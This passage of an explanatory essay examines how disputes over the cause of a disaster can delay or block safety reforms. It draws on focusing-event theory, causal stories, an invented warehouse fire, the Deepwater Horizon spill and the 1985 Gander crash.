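# Disputed causes and failed reform after disasters

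## What it means for the cause of a disaster to be disputed

After a disaster, people who want a particular safety rule usually argue that it would have prevented or reduced the harm, so they need an account of what caused that harm. A cause is disputed when informed people hold rival accounts of it because evidence is missing or because they weigh agreed facts differently. Such disputes have followed plane crashes, epidemics and industrial explosions, and some of the rules proposed afterwards never took effect. Working out whether a dispute is why a rule failed to take effect requires some terms from political science, accident investigation, law and philosophy.

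Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 but defined it loosely, and Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's definition in full. It covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or reveal the possibility of it, that concentrate the harm on one place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

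Kingdon thought such events mattered because they open a policy window, a limited time in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. He thought problems, policy proposals and politics mostly develop separately. A window opens when someone links an existing proposal to a problem that officials suddenly care about, at a time when the politics are favourable. It closes when attention shifts.

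Birkland (2019), in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes how advocates present a disaster as a failure of policy and argue that their rule would have prevented it or reduced the damage. Birkland had once assumed that a disaster helps advocates by making its causes clearer. He now calls that view incomplete at best, because more attention and information do not necessarily leave people with fewer interpretations. He lists lax tanker regulation, a crew's inattention on one day and the national demand for petroleum among the possible "real causes" of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A person could accept every fact about the spill and still not know which of these to choose.

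### A warehouse fire

An invented case helps show what people disagree about. A warehouse at the edge of a town catches fire, and the fire spreads to the houses next door and kills four people. Within weeks, investigators establish most of the facts. The owner had stacked drums of an oxidiser, a chemical that supplies oxygen to a fire, against a wall of wooden pallets. The building had no sprinklers, and no law required them. The town's fire inspector was supposed to visit in the spring but had a backlog and never came.

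Nobody can establish what lit the pallets. A battery charger for the forklift trucks stood against that wall and had overheated before. Workers on the night shift smoked in the same corner. Someone had also cut a hole in the fence, so an intruder could have started the fire.

A necessary cause is a factor without which the disaster would not have happened in the circumstances. Lawyers apply the same idea as the "but-for" test, under which a defendant's act is a factual cause of a harm if the victim would not have suffered that harm but for the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and torts (the law of compensation for wrongs). The philosopher William Dray, in *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis* (1957), stresses that the test concerns one particular event. Many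 warehouses burn down without a drum of oxidiser in them, but that does not refute the claim that a particular warehouse would have survived without one. To apply the test, one imagines the factor absent and judges what would have followed, given everything else one knows about the case.

Without the spark, there would have been no fire that night. With proper storage, we can suppose the experts agree, a spark would have charred a few pallets and gone out. Sprinklers would not have stopped the pallets from catching fire, but the fire chief is confident that they would have kept the fire inside the building. The lack of sprinklers was then necessary for the four deaths but not for the fire, so whether it was necessary for "the disaster" depends on what exactly that term covers. The effect of the missed inspection is less certain. An inspector would probably have noticed the drums and might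 have ordered the owner to move them, and the owner might have obeyed.

Investigators call a factor like the missed inspection a contributing factor, meaning a condition that made the disaster more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it alone. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines the term similarly in Annex 13, its rules for accident investigation. A contributing factor may also be a necessary cause. ICAO's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008) describes accidents in general as several enabling factors coming together, each necessary and none sufficient. The philosopher Mackie (1965) made a similar point about experts who blame a house fire on a short-circuit. They mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together enough to burn the house down, not that it could have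 done so alone. They also mean that no other sufficient set was present at the time.

### Three disputes about one fire

People can disagree about what happened, which of several agreed factors should be called "the" cause, and who should be held responsible for the harm. Newspaper reports and committee hearings tend to combine these disagreements, although each would have to be settled in a different way.

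The dispute over what happened is about what ignited the fire. American fire investigators use NFPA 921, a guide issued by the National Fire Protection Association. *Factsheet for NFPA 921*, from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), summarizes its method. Investigators first work out where the fire began. For each possible source of ignition there, they write a hypothesis that covers the source, the first material to burn, the oxidant and the sequence of events. They then test every hypothesis against all the data and the principles of fire science, and may declare the cause only if exactly one remains. In the warehouse fire, three remain: the charger, a cigarette and an arsonist. The investigators therefore report an undetermined cause, an official finding that the evidence does not single out one cause.

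Other investigators would report a probable cause, the one they consider most likely, using a standard lower than legal proof. An agency using that standard could name the charger if it looked somewhat more likely than the cigarette or the intruder, even though the fire investigators named no cause on the same evidence. It helps to know which standard an agency uses before drawing strong conclusions from its verdict.

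LP Gas' *Scientific processes used to determine cause and origin of fires* warns that readers also easily misunderstand the label "undetermined", which generally means that nobody has investigated the fire or that the investigation is still going on. Randy Watson, who chaired the committee behind NFPA 921, described in NFPA Journal (2020) an investigator who marked a fire "undetermined" because he or she could not establish what the homeowner had intended. Intent bears on who is responsible for a fire, which is a separate question from how it started. Watson wrote that this confusion, together with officials' fear of challenges to their classifications, had put a disproportionate number of fires in the "undetermined" category and made the national statistics less accurate. The committee dropped the chapter on classification from the 2021 edition of NFPA 921.

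Now suppose that a neighbour finds doorbell camera footage of the charger bursting into flame at ten past two. This ends the dispute over what happened. Everyone accepts the footage, yet the fire chief still says the cause was the lack of sprinklers, a chemist says it was the drums, a town councillor says it was the missed inspection, and the owner says it was the charger.

According to Dray, a person who calls something the cause must show that it was necessary and have a reason, which comes from the inquiry, for singling it out from the other necessary conditions. He borrows an example from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in which a chemist, a night-watchman and an investigator from City Hall each name a different cause of the same explosion. If they quarrelled over which was really the cause, Dray writes, someone would have to point out that the answer depends partly on what steps each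 of them hopes to find for avoiding another explosion. John Stuart Mill had gone further in 1843 and denied that anyone has the right, philosophically speaking, to call one condition the cause and withhold that name from the rest.

There is some pattern to what people pick out as the cause of an event. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, sets out the view of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré that people pick either something that departed from the normal course of things or a free and deliberate human act. People don't blame an ordinary fire on the oxygen in the air, but they might well do so if the fire broke out in a laboratory that takes special precautions to keep oxygen out. Summers argues that experiments in psychology support both principles.

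The warehouse dispute is difficult because people can choose what to call normal. Half the warehouses in the county have no sprinklers, so the owner considers their absence normal. The fire chief compares the warehouse with modern buildings and finds their absence scandalous. Hart and Honoré noted that what is normal is very often a product of habit, custom or convention. Some legal scholars treat the choice among necessary factors as a matter of policy that has little to do with common sense. On that view, no amount of evidence could settle the dispute. On Hart and Honoré's view, a survey of other warehouses might at least narrow it, but neither view gives any reason to expect that footage of the charger would.

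Evidence about the spark can still affect what people call the cause. If the camera had caught a man climbing through the fence and putting a match to the pallets, most people would have named him as the cause and treated the drums and the missing sprinklers as background, even though both were just as necessary as before. Dray points out, however, that a factor begins to lose its claim to be the cause if something else was quite likely to have had the same effect. The building had an overheating charger, smokers and a hole in the fence, all within reach of an oxidiser, so something was going to start a fire, and it is reasonable to care less about which spark did.

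Accident investigators have also disagreed about whether to name causes. Before a meeting in 2008, ICAO invited comments from its member states, and some agreed that crash reports should list "contributing factors" instead of "causes". Others replied that without an official cause, interested parties would supply their own, which might be wrong or irrelevant. The ICAO (2008) meeting settled on "causes and contributing factors", which only partly satisfied the pilots' unions. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" and that the public then takes it as a finding of blame. Annex 13 states that naming a cause implies no fault or liability, but Argentina, Australia, Brazil and several other countries still avoid the word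 in their reports.

The remaining dispute is over who is liable, which courts can settle without identifying a single cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, Anglo-American law commonly holds every one of them fully liable, so the warehouse owner and the charger's maker might each owe the families the whole sum. The town could escape liability even if its inspector would certainly have prevented the fire by acting, because the law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent harm unless a special duty applies. If an arsonist lit the pallets, his deliberate act could "break the causal chain" and relieve the owner of liability for deaths that better storage would have prevented. Even correct rulings on these questions give legislators almost no guidance on whether warehouses should have sprinklers.

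Judgments about blame also affect which cause people call "the" cause. Dray's example is two historians who argue over whether Hitler's invasion of Poland or Chamberlain's pledge to defend it caused the Second World War. They largely agree about the events and whether each was necessary, but disagree about who was to blame. Each will call an act the cause only if he is prepared to hold someone responsible for it. The councillor who names the missed inspection as the cause may also be judging who was to blame.

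### Which fixes depend on the spark

Each explanation of what lit the pallets suggests its own rule: a safety standard for chargers, a ban on smoking in warehouses, or guards and better fences. A specific fix is a rule or design change aimed at one claimed cause. The dispute over "the" cause leads to other proposals, such as separate storage for oxidisers, compulsory sprinklers and a legal deadline for inspections. The dispute over who must answer for the fire leads to still others, perhaps compulsory insurance for owners or a law that transfers inspections from the town to the state.

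The physical measures fare as follows under the three accounts of the spark.

| Proposed fix | If the charger did it | If a cigarette did it | If an arsonist did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard for chargers | Prevents the fire | No effect | No effect |
| Smoking ban | No effect | Prevents the fire, if workers obey | No effect |
| Guards and fences | No effect | No effect | May prevent the fire |
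| Separate storage of oxidisers | Keeps the fire small | Keeps the fire small | Probably keeps it small, unless he brings his own fuel |
| Sprinklers | Contain the fire | Contain the fire | Contain it, unless he shuts off the water |
| Inspections on time | Help if the owner then moves the drums | Same | Same |

Separate storage and sprinklers are cause-independent fixes: they would have prevented or reduced the harm whichever account is right. Inspections belong with them more loosely, since their value hangs on what the inspector and the owner would have done. As the last column suggests, cause-independence comes in degrees. An advocate of sprinklers can stay out of the argument about the spark altogether, while an advocate of charger standards loses the main exhibit if the footage shows a cigarette. (Chargers might need a standard anyway, but the case would have to rest on other fires.)

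An advocate of sprinklers must still show that they would have contained the fire. The owner may hire an engineer to argue that no ordinary sprinkler would have contained a fire fed by an oxidiser. The engineer's argument is also a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, and evidence could contradict it.

### Situations that resemble a disputed cause

A cause can be undetermined without being disputed. For example, investigators may report that they cannot tell whether a charger or a cigarette started a fire. If the owner, the insurer and the families accept this, there is no political dispute over the cause, and the town can go on to decide about sprinklers.

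People sometimes agree that one firm is to blame even though the physical cause is unknown. The whole town may hold the owner responsible for the poor state of the site, whatever lit the pallets. This agreement makes it easier to punish the owner, but it gives lawmakers less help in choosing a rule for other owners, because people may blame the same firm for different failings, some involving the drums and others the sprinklers.

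Party conflict over a known cause is the hardest to distinguish from a real dispute about cause. For example, every member of the state legislature might accept the charger, the drums and the missing sprinklers as causes, while one party votes against a sprinkler law because it thinks the law costs too much or that towns should decide for themselves. The parties differ over values and money. A useful test is whether the opponents would change their position if the causal question went against them. If they would still vote no, they are not really disputing the cause, even if they talk about little else. In practice, disputes about cause and disputes about policy mix because, as Birkland notes, groups that already favour a policy define the problem so that their policy is the answer. Deborah Stone calls the resulting accounts causal stories.

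### What counts as failed reform

Whether reform failed depends on what somebody proposed. Suppose the fire chief's allies introduce a bill that requires sprinklers within two years in every warehouse holding oxidisers, old or new. The bill can fail by never becoming law, by becoming law only nine years later, or by passing promptly with a deadline nine years away. It can also fail if the legislature weakens it, for instance by exempting existing buildings like the one that burned, or if a later government repeals it before many owners have installed sprinklers.

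The test of a successful reform is whether owners must now do something they could previously leave undone. Passing some law is too easy a standard. DeLeo and colleagues caution that new legislation after a disaster is no evidence that anybody learned from it, because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. For example, a grant to the town's fire department would be welcome, but it would still leave the next warehouse without sprinklers.

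How long a reform can be delayed before it counts as a failure is partly a matter of judgement. Birkland has looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, but grants that some take much longer. Two years is a reasonable point to start calling a rule late, because attention fades quickly and, in his account, opponents often need only hold out until it does. A rule adopted after ten years may still save lives, but it comes too late for people who died in the meantime.

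A reform can fail in this sense whether or not the proposal was a good one, and whether or not the dispute over the cause was the reason it failed. Birkland says that a focusing event does not guarantee any change, and proposals also fail after disasters whose causes everyone accepts. To attribute a failure to the dispute, one would want evidence that officials or legislators relied on the uncertainty when they rejected a rule, and some sign that they would otherwise have accepted it.

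## Why a dispute over cause could block a specific fix

A dispute over the cause of a disaster could keep a specific fix from becoming law in the following way:

1. Lawmakers adopt a specific fix only if enough of them accept the causal story behind it.
2. While informed people dispute the cause, no single causal story wins that much acceptance.
3. While the dispute lasts, the existing rules stay in force, and the public and officials gradually stop paying attention.
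4. Therefore, the specific fix fails.

The conclusion follows only if attention fades before the dispute is resolved. If the footage of the warehouse charger had turned up within a week, advocates of a charger standard would still have had most of the policy window left. The argument also does not apply to fixes that work whatever the cause, such as sprinklers. Political scientists have given reasons to believe each premise, but all are open to objection.

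### What a causal story does for a rule

The idea that a rule needs an accepted causal story comes largely from the political scientist Deborah Stone, who set it out in 1989 in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. A causal story is an account of who or what caused a harm, and so of who should change. One of Stone's examples is deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers. People can blame the drivers, the design of the cars or roads, police who rarely enforce the law, or bars that keep serving. A legislator who blames the bars will want to regulate the sale of alcohol, while one who blames the roads will want to pay to rebuild them.

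Stone sorts causal stories into four types by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of a public policy textbook, describes accidental causes as matters of accident, fate or luck, for which nobody is at fault. Intentional causes involve somebody who knowingly did harm. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act whose result nobody wanted. A mechanical cause is something without a will of its own, such as a machine or a fixed office routine, that does what its designers set it up to do. People could tell all four types of story about the warehouse fire.

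| Type of cause | A story about the warehouse | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A sound, well-kept charger failed by freak chance | Perhaps nothing |
| Intentional | An arsonist lit the pallets | Prosecution, guards and fences |
| Inadvertent | The owner put the drums there without knowing the danger | Training, or a storage rule |
| Mechanical | The town's scheduling system put small sites last, as its designers meant it to | A legal deadline for inspections |

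Stone argues that people call for government action more readily when they trace a problem to purposeful human acts than when they see it as an accident. Someone who opposes a storage rule may therefore only need to persuade people that the fire was bad luck, rather than prove that an arsonist lit it.

Lonna Atkeson and Cherie Maestas similarly connect blame to reform in *Catastrophic Politics*, their book about public opinion after Hurricane Katrina. They argue that strong emotion and heavy news coverage lead people to assign blame after a catastrophe, and that the blame points them towards particular reforms.

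The account of a disaster's cause matters even to a legislator who cares only about costs and benefits. Suppose, hypothetically, that another disaster will cause a loss of 100 unless somebody acts. A specific fix costs 60 and prevents the whole loss, but only if the account behind it is true. A cause-independent fix costs 40 and halves the loss whichever account is true. The expected benefit of the specific fix is 100 multiplied by the legislator's confidence in the account, so its net benefit is that amount minus 60. The net benefit of the cause-independent fix is 10.

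| Confidence in the account | Specific fix | Cause-independent fix |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 − 60 = 30 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| 70% | 70 − 60 = 10 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| 60% | 60 − 60 = 0 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| 50% | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

At 90% confidence the specific fix is easily the better buy. Below 70% the cause-independent fix is better, although the specific fix still pays for itself until confidence drops to 60%. At 50% the specific fix is a waste of money. A legislator could therefore reject it without being timid or under anyone's influence, simply because the evidence for the account is too weak for the price. (The calculation leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence.)

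One objection is that lawmakers need only enough confidence to justify the cost of a rule, which may be far less than agreement on the cause. If the specific fix cost 10 instead of 60, the same calculation would favor it at any confidence above 10%, and a legislator could sensibly vote for it while thinking the account behind it was probably wrong. The cause of the last fire matters to this calculation only as evidence about what is likely to cause the next.

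Lawmakers may also support a rule for reasons that have little to do with the disaster. Kingdon noted that many proposals predate it. A legislator who has wanted a charger standard for ten years will vote for one after the fire whatever the investigators report. The first premise is most plausible for an expensive rule that few people wanted before the disaster.

### Why one story may not win

People who dispute a cause often have a stake in the answer. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) describes the period after a crisis as a "framing contest", in which governments and their critics offer rival accounts of what happened, why, and who was responsible. Both sides try to escape blame, strengthen their political position and defend the policies they favour. A minister whose department missed an inspection has a reason to blame a fire on an arsonist rather than a charger,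 and will still have that reason after a report finds the charger more likely.

Stone writes that the sides in such contests act as if they want to find the true cause but are "always struggling to influence which idea is selected to guide policy" (quoted in Warnement, 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). If she is right, new evidence may give each side new material but do little to settle the dispute.

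Many participants also choose an explanation before there is much evidence. The political scientist Melissa Merry argues in *Framing Environmental Disaster* that interest groups explain a disaster long before investigations are finished. Her case is the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico. An explosion there on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and started a spill of more than 200 million gallons of oil. BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton each tried to shift the blame to the others.

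For an earlier draft paper, *Framing a Disaster in Multiple Media*, Merry collected 1,394 blog posts, emails, press releases and pieces of testimony about the spill from 33 American environmental groups. Nearly all date from the five months between the explosion and the final sealing of the well. She and a second coder recorded whom each one blamed and for what, and agreed on 93% of the items.

The groups began assigning blame within days. On 24 April a blog post by the League of Conservation Voters blamed the blowout on Americans' addiction to oil. In an email on 10 May the League noted that leaders were still scrambling to investigate the cause, but told its supporters that the real cause was clearly dependence on oil. In the first ten days more than 20% of the groups' communications mentioned addiction to oil. Merry calls the practice "blame-casting". She thinks it makes sense for groups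 that don't know how long a policy window will stay open, because they can reuse stories they have already tried out on supporters and change only a few details.

The number of communications that blamed someone peaked between 21 and 30 days after the explosion and then fell along with attention to the spill. The share that blamed someone stayed between about 50% and 70%, with no consistent trend. If groups had built their explanations from the evidence, one might expect blame to have become more common as the evidence came in. The lack of such a rise supports the second premise to some extent, because a group that has told its members that the real cause is clear will find it awkward to change its mind.

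Other results in the same data count against the premise. BP was the least mentioned of the four main targets in the first ten days, and the groups turned on it only later, partly in response to its clean-up. They also blamed the federal government more often after investigators exposed corruption in the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. Evidence apparently changed some of what they said. Only 13.6% of the communications blamed anyone for causing the spill, while about 27% blamed someone for the response and 33% for some other harm, such as politicians taking money from oil companies. Much of the argument would therefore have gone on even if everyone had agreed about the cause.

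All 33 groups were also on roughly the same side. Merry's data do not cover what the oil companies claimed or whether any legislator believed either side, and she acknowledges that it is hard to show that groups' explanations influence policy.

People may agree more after a disaster than they do in ordinary politics. Atkeson and Maestas point out that people who normally avoid the news follow a catastrophe, that many of them think harder than usual about what they hear, and that journalists replace politicians as the main interpreters of events. One explanation could then spread across party lines before the parties had settled on explanations of their own.

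A more basic objection is that one side can win a framing contest while the other still disputes the cause. If 60 of 100 legislators believe the charger started the fire, they can pass a charger standard even if the other 40 blame a cigarette. A dispute blocks a rule only if it divides people whose votes are needed to pass it.

### Eighty-five votes for reform and no reform

Suppose a legislature has 100 members and a bill needs 60 votes, the number the United States Senate needs to end debate on most bills. After the warehouse fire, 45 members blame the charger and support only fix A, a charger standard. Another 40 blame a cigarette and support only fix B, a smoking ban with serious enforcement. The other 15 want no new rule. Although 85 members want reform, fix A gets 45 votes and fix B gets 40, so both fail.

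Whether the 85 should get past the dispute by passing both fixes together depends on the cost. Suppose that each fix costs 60, as in the earlier calculation, that one of the two accounts is true, and that each reformer is 90% confident in his or her own. Both fixes together would cost 120 to prevent a loss of 100. A supporter of fix A expects a net benefit of 30 from A alone and a net loss of 20 from both, so she would rather have no reform than both fixes. Supporters of fix B would too, for the same reason.

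If each fix cost only 30, the package would cost 60 and prevent the whole loss, for a net benefit of 40. All 85 reformers should prefer that to nothing. But a supporter of fix A expects a net benefit of 60 from A alone and regards most of the money for B as wasted. She may hold out for A if she thinks she can get it.

A package can fail in the legislature even if the supporters of each fix prefer it to nothing. Suppose an opponent of all reform moves to strike fix B from the bill. The 45 supporters of A would rather have A alone, and if they vote with the 15 opponents, the motion gets 60 votes. The bill then contains only fix A, gets 45 votes and fails. The supporters of A could prevent this by voting against the amendment, but they would have to explain to voters why they had supported a smoking ban they thought pointless.

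Blame can also block a fix. A legislator who votes for fix B concedes in public that a cigarette may have started the fire. That concession is larger if her allies are suing the charger's maker than if the dispute is only about physics. Stone argues that causal stories identify who should be punished, which helps explain why people may refuse a compromise that would cost them little money.

The other option is the cause-independent fix, which costs 40 and brings a net benefit of 10 on either account. All 85 reformers should prefer it to nothing, and it has the votes to pass. But if fixes A and B cost 60 each, each side expects a net benefit of 30 from its own fix and only 10 from the cause-independent one. A legislator who thinks her own fix has more than a one-in-three chance of eventually passing therefore expects to gain more by holding out for it. Both sides can think this at once, and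 if both hold out, they may get no fix at all.

The 85 reformers in this legislature have made up their minds about the cause, but they disagree. Of these, 45 put the probability that the charger was the cause at 90%, and 40 put it at 10%. Because the average is about 52%, an observer might describe the legislature as undecided and recommend more research. Research would help only if it were strong enough to change some of the reformers' minds.

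### Holding back when nobody knows

Some legislators really are unsure of the cause, and psychologists have found that people who are unsure sometimes fail to choose an option that they would choose whatever the truth turned out to be. This violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If someone prefers an option knowing that an event has happened, and also prefers it knowing that the event has not happened, they should prefer it without knowing which is the case.

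For example, a student might book a holiday if she passes an exam, as a reward, and also if she fails, as a consolation. Under the sure-thing principle, she should book now. But until she knows the result, she has neither reason to book, so she may put it off. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, report violations of the principle in choices about holidays and gambles. They suggest that people who don't know the outcome are often reluctant to think through what each possibility would mean for their choice.

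A later team closely repeated the experiments with 890 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. In a problem about paying to know the outcome before choosing, the effect was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37), larger than the original 0.22. In a problem about accepting a gamble, it was 0.11, compared with 0.26 originally, and the confidence interval included zero. The evidence that people will pay to learn something before they choose is much stronger than the evidence that uncertainty makes them less willing to gamble.

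This research applies more to sprinklers than to a charger standard, because a legislator who would vote for sprinklers whatever the cause is inconsistent if she waits to learn it. Waiting is consistent if she would vote for a charger standard only if the charger started the fire. She might want sprinklers after a charger fire because equipment always fails eventually, and after a cigarette fire because workers will always smoke where they shouldn't. While the cause is unknown, she may feel that she has no clear reason for sprinklers and vote for another inquiry, much like someone who pays for information before deciding. If so, a dispute over cause could delay even fixes that don't depend on the cause, which is a stronger conclusion than that of the numbered argument.

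The experiments show that individuals can make this mistake, but they don't measure how often it blocks a law. The participants made hypothetical choices about their own money and leisure, alone and without being lobbied. Legislators have staff who can set out the possibilities, which should make the mistake less common. But they also have to give reasons for their votes in public, and "we don't know what started it, but we want sprinklers" may sound like a weaker reason than it is.

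Tversky and Shafir found that people followed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would prefer under each outcome, which suggests a simple remedy. A committee chair could ask members how they would vote on sprinklers if the charger were to blame, and how they would vote if the cigarette were, before holding the real vote. This would not help with a specific fix, because each member's answer would depend on the cause.

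### How delay protects the existing rules

A bill needs votes to pass, so if legislators can't agree on a cause and do nothing, warehouses keep operating under the rules in force on the night of the fire. Birkland observed that opponents often need only hold out until attention fades, and they can do so by prolonging the argument about the cause. This gives them a motive to manufacture doubt, meaning to create or exaggerate uncertainty for their own benefit, though honest disagreement would delay a bill just as long.

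Attention to a disaster can fade before investigators finish their work. The environmental groups' communications about the Gulf spill peaked between 11 and 20 days after the explosion, though the oil flowed for about three months. Atkeson and Maestas list 15 major disasters between 1986 and 2010 that led the American programme *NBC Nightly News* on at least six of the first 14 evenings. The 11 September 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina led it on all 14, but the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led it on only eight. The count stops after two weeks, so it can't show when viewers or officials lost interest, but several of these unusually prominent disasters had already lost the top spot on some evenings.

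A disputed cause might also stay in the news longer than an undetermined one that nobody argues about. Merry notes that people tire of hearing the same argument repeated and that groups hold their interest by responding to new developments. In her data, blame for the response to the spill fell more slowly than blame for causing it and peaked again in early August, when there were new quarrels about the clean-up. A dispute over the cause can also produce new developments, such as leaked documents, rival experts and further hearings.

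The old rules don't always stay in force during an inquiry. After the Gulf explosion, the Obama administration temporarily stopped deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the moratorium, and the administration then reinstated it. A temporary ban reverses the usual effect of delay, because it gives companies that want to drill a reason to want the dispute settled. The Department of the Interior also strengthened its safety requirements for offshore drilling, which it could do without 60 votes in the Senate because it already had the legal power.

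Congress did less. Two bills on responding to spills died, one after passing the House, and an attempt to raise the limit on oil companies' liability for spills also failed. The dispute among BP, Transocean and Halliburton doesn't explain these failures. A higher limit, for example, would have applied whichever company's error caused the blowout. Merry attributes such failures at least partly to the strength of the oil lobby. She also suggests that the groups may have lost credibility by rushing to assign blame, because people may have thought they were exploiting a crisis.

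Finally, a proposal that misses one window may be adopted in a later one. Warnement cites Birkland's finding that earlier aviation disasters had already put many security proposals "on the shelf" by September 2001, which made it easier to adopt them quickly after the attacks. Those proposals were late by the standard of about two years, but years of debate had already done some of the work needed to adopt them. The third premise therefore better supports the conclusion that a disputed cause delays a specific fix than the conclusion that it blocks the fix permanently.

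### A disaster can use up the money for prevention

Reform can also fail after a disaster when there is no dispute. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a working paper from the London School of Economics, models how a climate disaster can lead a government to do less to prevent future disasters even though voters have become more worried about them. The disaster raises demand for mitigation, which here means efforts to reduce climate change and so the chance of later disasters, but it also destroys part of the country's output and leaves things to rebuild.

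In the model, voters estimate the future hazard, a measure of how likely the climate is to produce disasters, by the following equation:

perceived future hazard = ρH − αm + ψD + θψ(D − E[D])

H is today's hazard, ρ is the share of it that persists, m is the government's mitigation effort, and α is how well that effort works. D is 1 if a disaster has just happened and 0 otherwise, and ψ is how much a disaster should rationally raise the estimate of the hazard. E[D] is the probability of a disaster that people expected beforehand. The last term represents overreaction to surprising news, with strength θ. A disaster raises the perceived hazard by (1 + θ)ψ in total. If ψ is 10 and θ is 0.5, voters raise their estimate by 15 when they should raise it by 10.

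The government has to pay for mitigation and rebuilding out of what the disaster has left. If the country normally produces 100 and the disaster destroys a fifth of that, 80 remains for consumption, mitigation and reconstruction together. The government wants to be re-elected, so it spends on mitigation until any further spending would take more from voters in consumption than the reduced risk is worth to them. After the disaster, voters may value mitigation more, but they also have less to live on, so giving up consumption hurts them more. Mitigation falls if the second effect is larger. In some versions of the model, fear of another disaster also makes rebuilding more valuable, which draws more money away from mitigation.

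Galanis and colleagues find that even a severe disaster does not guarantee government action. A more severe disaster gives voters more to lose next time, but it also destroys more of the resources they would use for prevention. The value of reducing the risk a little further can level off when people already think another disaster is likely, while the shortage of resources keeps getting worse. The most severe disasters may therefore be especially likely to alarm people without leading to mitigation.

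The model contains one representative swing voter with one belief about the hazard, so its results don't require any disagreement about the cause. After the disaster, that voter is more convinced than before that mitigation is needed, but the government may still cut it.

To illustrate the model, Galanis and colleagues look at 1990, when eight major storms hit Western Europe. They call a year extreme for a country if the country had a number of climate-related disasters more than four standard deviations above its average. 1990 was extreme for Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. They compare these four with 12 other Western European countries. None of the 16 had passed a mitigation law in the 1980s. Over the following decade, the four hard-hit countries passed fewer such laws than the others, and the gap became statistically significant at the 10% level after three years. Surveys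 also suggest that concern about global warming grew more between 1989 and 1991 in countries where the storms did more economic damage.

The evidence is thin because it covers only four countries, 10% is a lenient standard, and Denmark and Finland may have differed from France and Italy in many ways besides the weather. Galanis and colleagues say the comparison illustrates the model and does not test it. They also cite researchers who found little or no link between disasters and mitigation policy, but a weak link could have several explanations.

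A dispute over cause is one possible explanation for why the storms did not lead to a burst of legislation, since voters in 1990 may have doubted that climate change had anything to do with them. That doubt does less to explain why the countries with the most storms passed fewer laws than their neighbours, unless voters there were more doubtful. A shortage of resources explains that difference more easily, if the difference is real.

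The resource explanation is less convincing for many other disasters. A plane crash or a warehouse fire destroys a negligible part of a nation's output, so a national legislature can hardly claim afterward that it can't afford reform, though the town where the warehouse stood might be able to. In the model, the resources that a disaster uses up also include administrative effort and political attention. Officials who spend a year rehousing families have less time to write a fire code, even if there is money for both.

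The two explanations predict that different proposals will fail. If the dispute is the obstacle, a specific fix should do worse than a fix of similar cost that doesn't depend on the cause, and the specific fix should do better once somebody finds footage that settles the dispute. If a lack of resources is the obstacle, cheap proposals should do better than expensive ones whatever cause they assume, and the footage should make little difference.

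A shortage of money can also make the same amount of doubt more damaging. If every unit of money is worth one and a half times as much after the disaster as before, the specific fix that costs 60 has an effective cost of 90, so it breaks even only at 90% confidence instead of 60%. A legislator who was 75% sure of the account would have voted for the fix in normal times but should now vote against it. The cause-independent fix that costs 40 now has an effective cost of 60 and still prevents a loss of only 50, so it fails as well, even among people who agree completely about what happened.

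## Plane crashes whose causes were contested

Plane crashes are a good place to look for the delay that the numbered argument predicts, because investigators' findings and regulators' rules both carry dates. Regulators also rarely need a legislature's votes. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or change a type of aircraft, when it finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share. It doesn't have to show that the condition caused a crash. A dispute over the cause should therefore hinder a specific fix less than it would in Congress, so if fixes stall anyway, that supports the argument.

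### Ice or fire at Gander

On 12 December 1985 a DC-8 belonging to the American charter airline Arrow Air stopped to refuel at Gander, Newfoundland. It was carrying eight crew and 248 American soldiers who were going home from peacekeeping duty in the Sinai. It took off in the dark, gained little height, descended over the Trans-Canada Highway and crashed about half a mile beyond the runway. All 256 people on board died.

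Canada's air-safety investigators took almost three years to report on the crash of an Arrow Air DC-8, and their nine-member board split five to four. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board's *Aviation Occurrence Report, Arrow Air Inc. Douglas DC-8-63 N950JW* (28 October 1988) gives the view of the majority, made up of the chairman and four other members. They could not determine the exact sequence of events, but they thought the weight of the evidence pointed to a stall, in which air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing loses lift. They named ice on the wing as the most probable cause.

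Freezing precipitation had fallen on the aircraft at Gander and nobody had de-iced it. The crew had also underestimated its weight by about 14,000 pounds, so they may have used take-off speeds that were too low. The majority cited a 1982 FAA circular, according to which frost or ice as rough as medium or coarse sandpaper can cut a wing's lift by 30% and raise drag by 40%. They also listed four earlier crashes, three of DC-9s and one of a DC-8, in which crews had taken off in icing weather without de-icing and stalled soon after leaving the ground.

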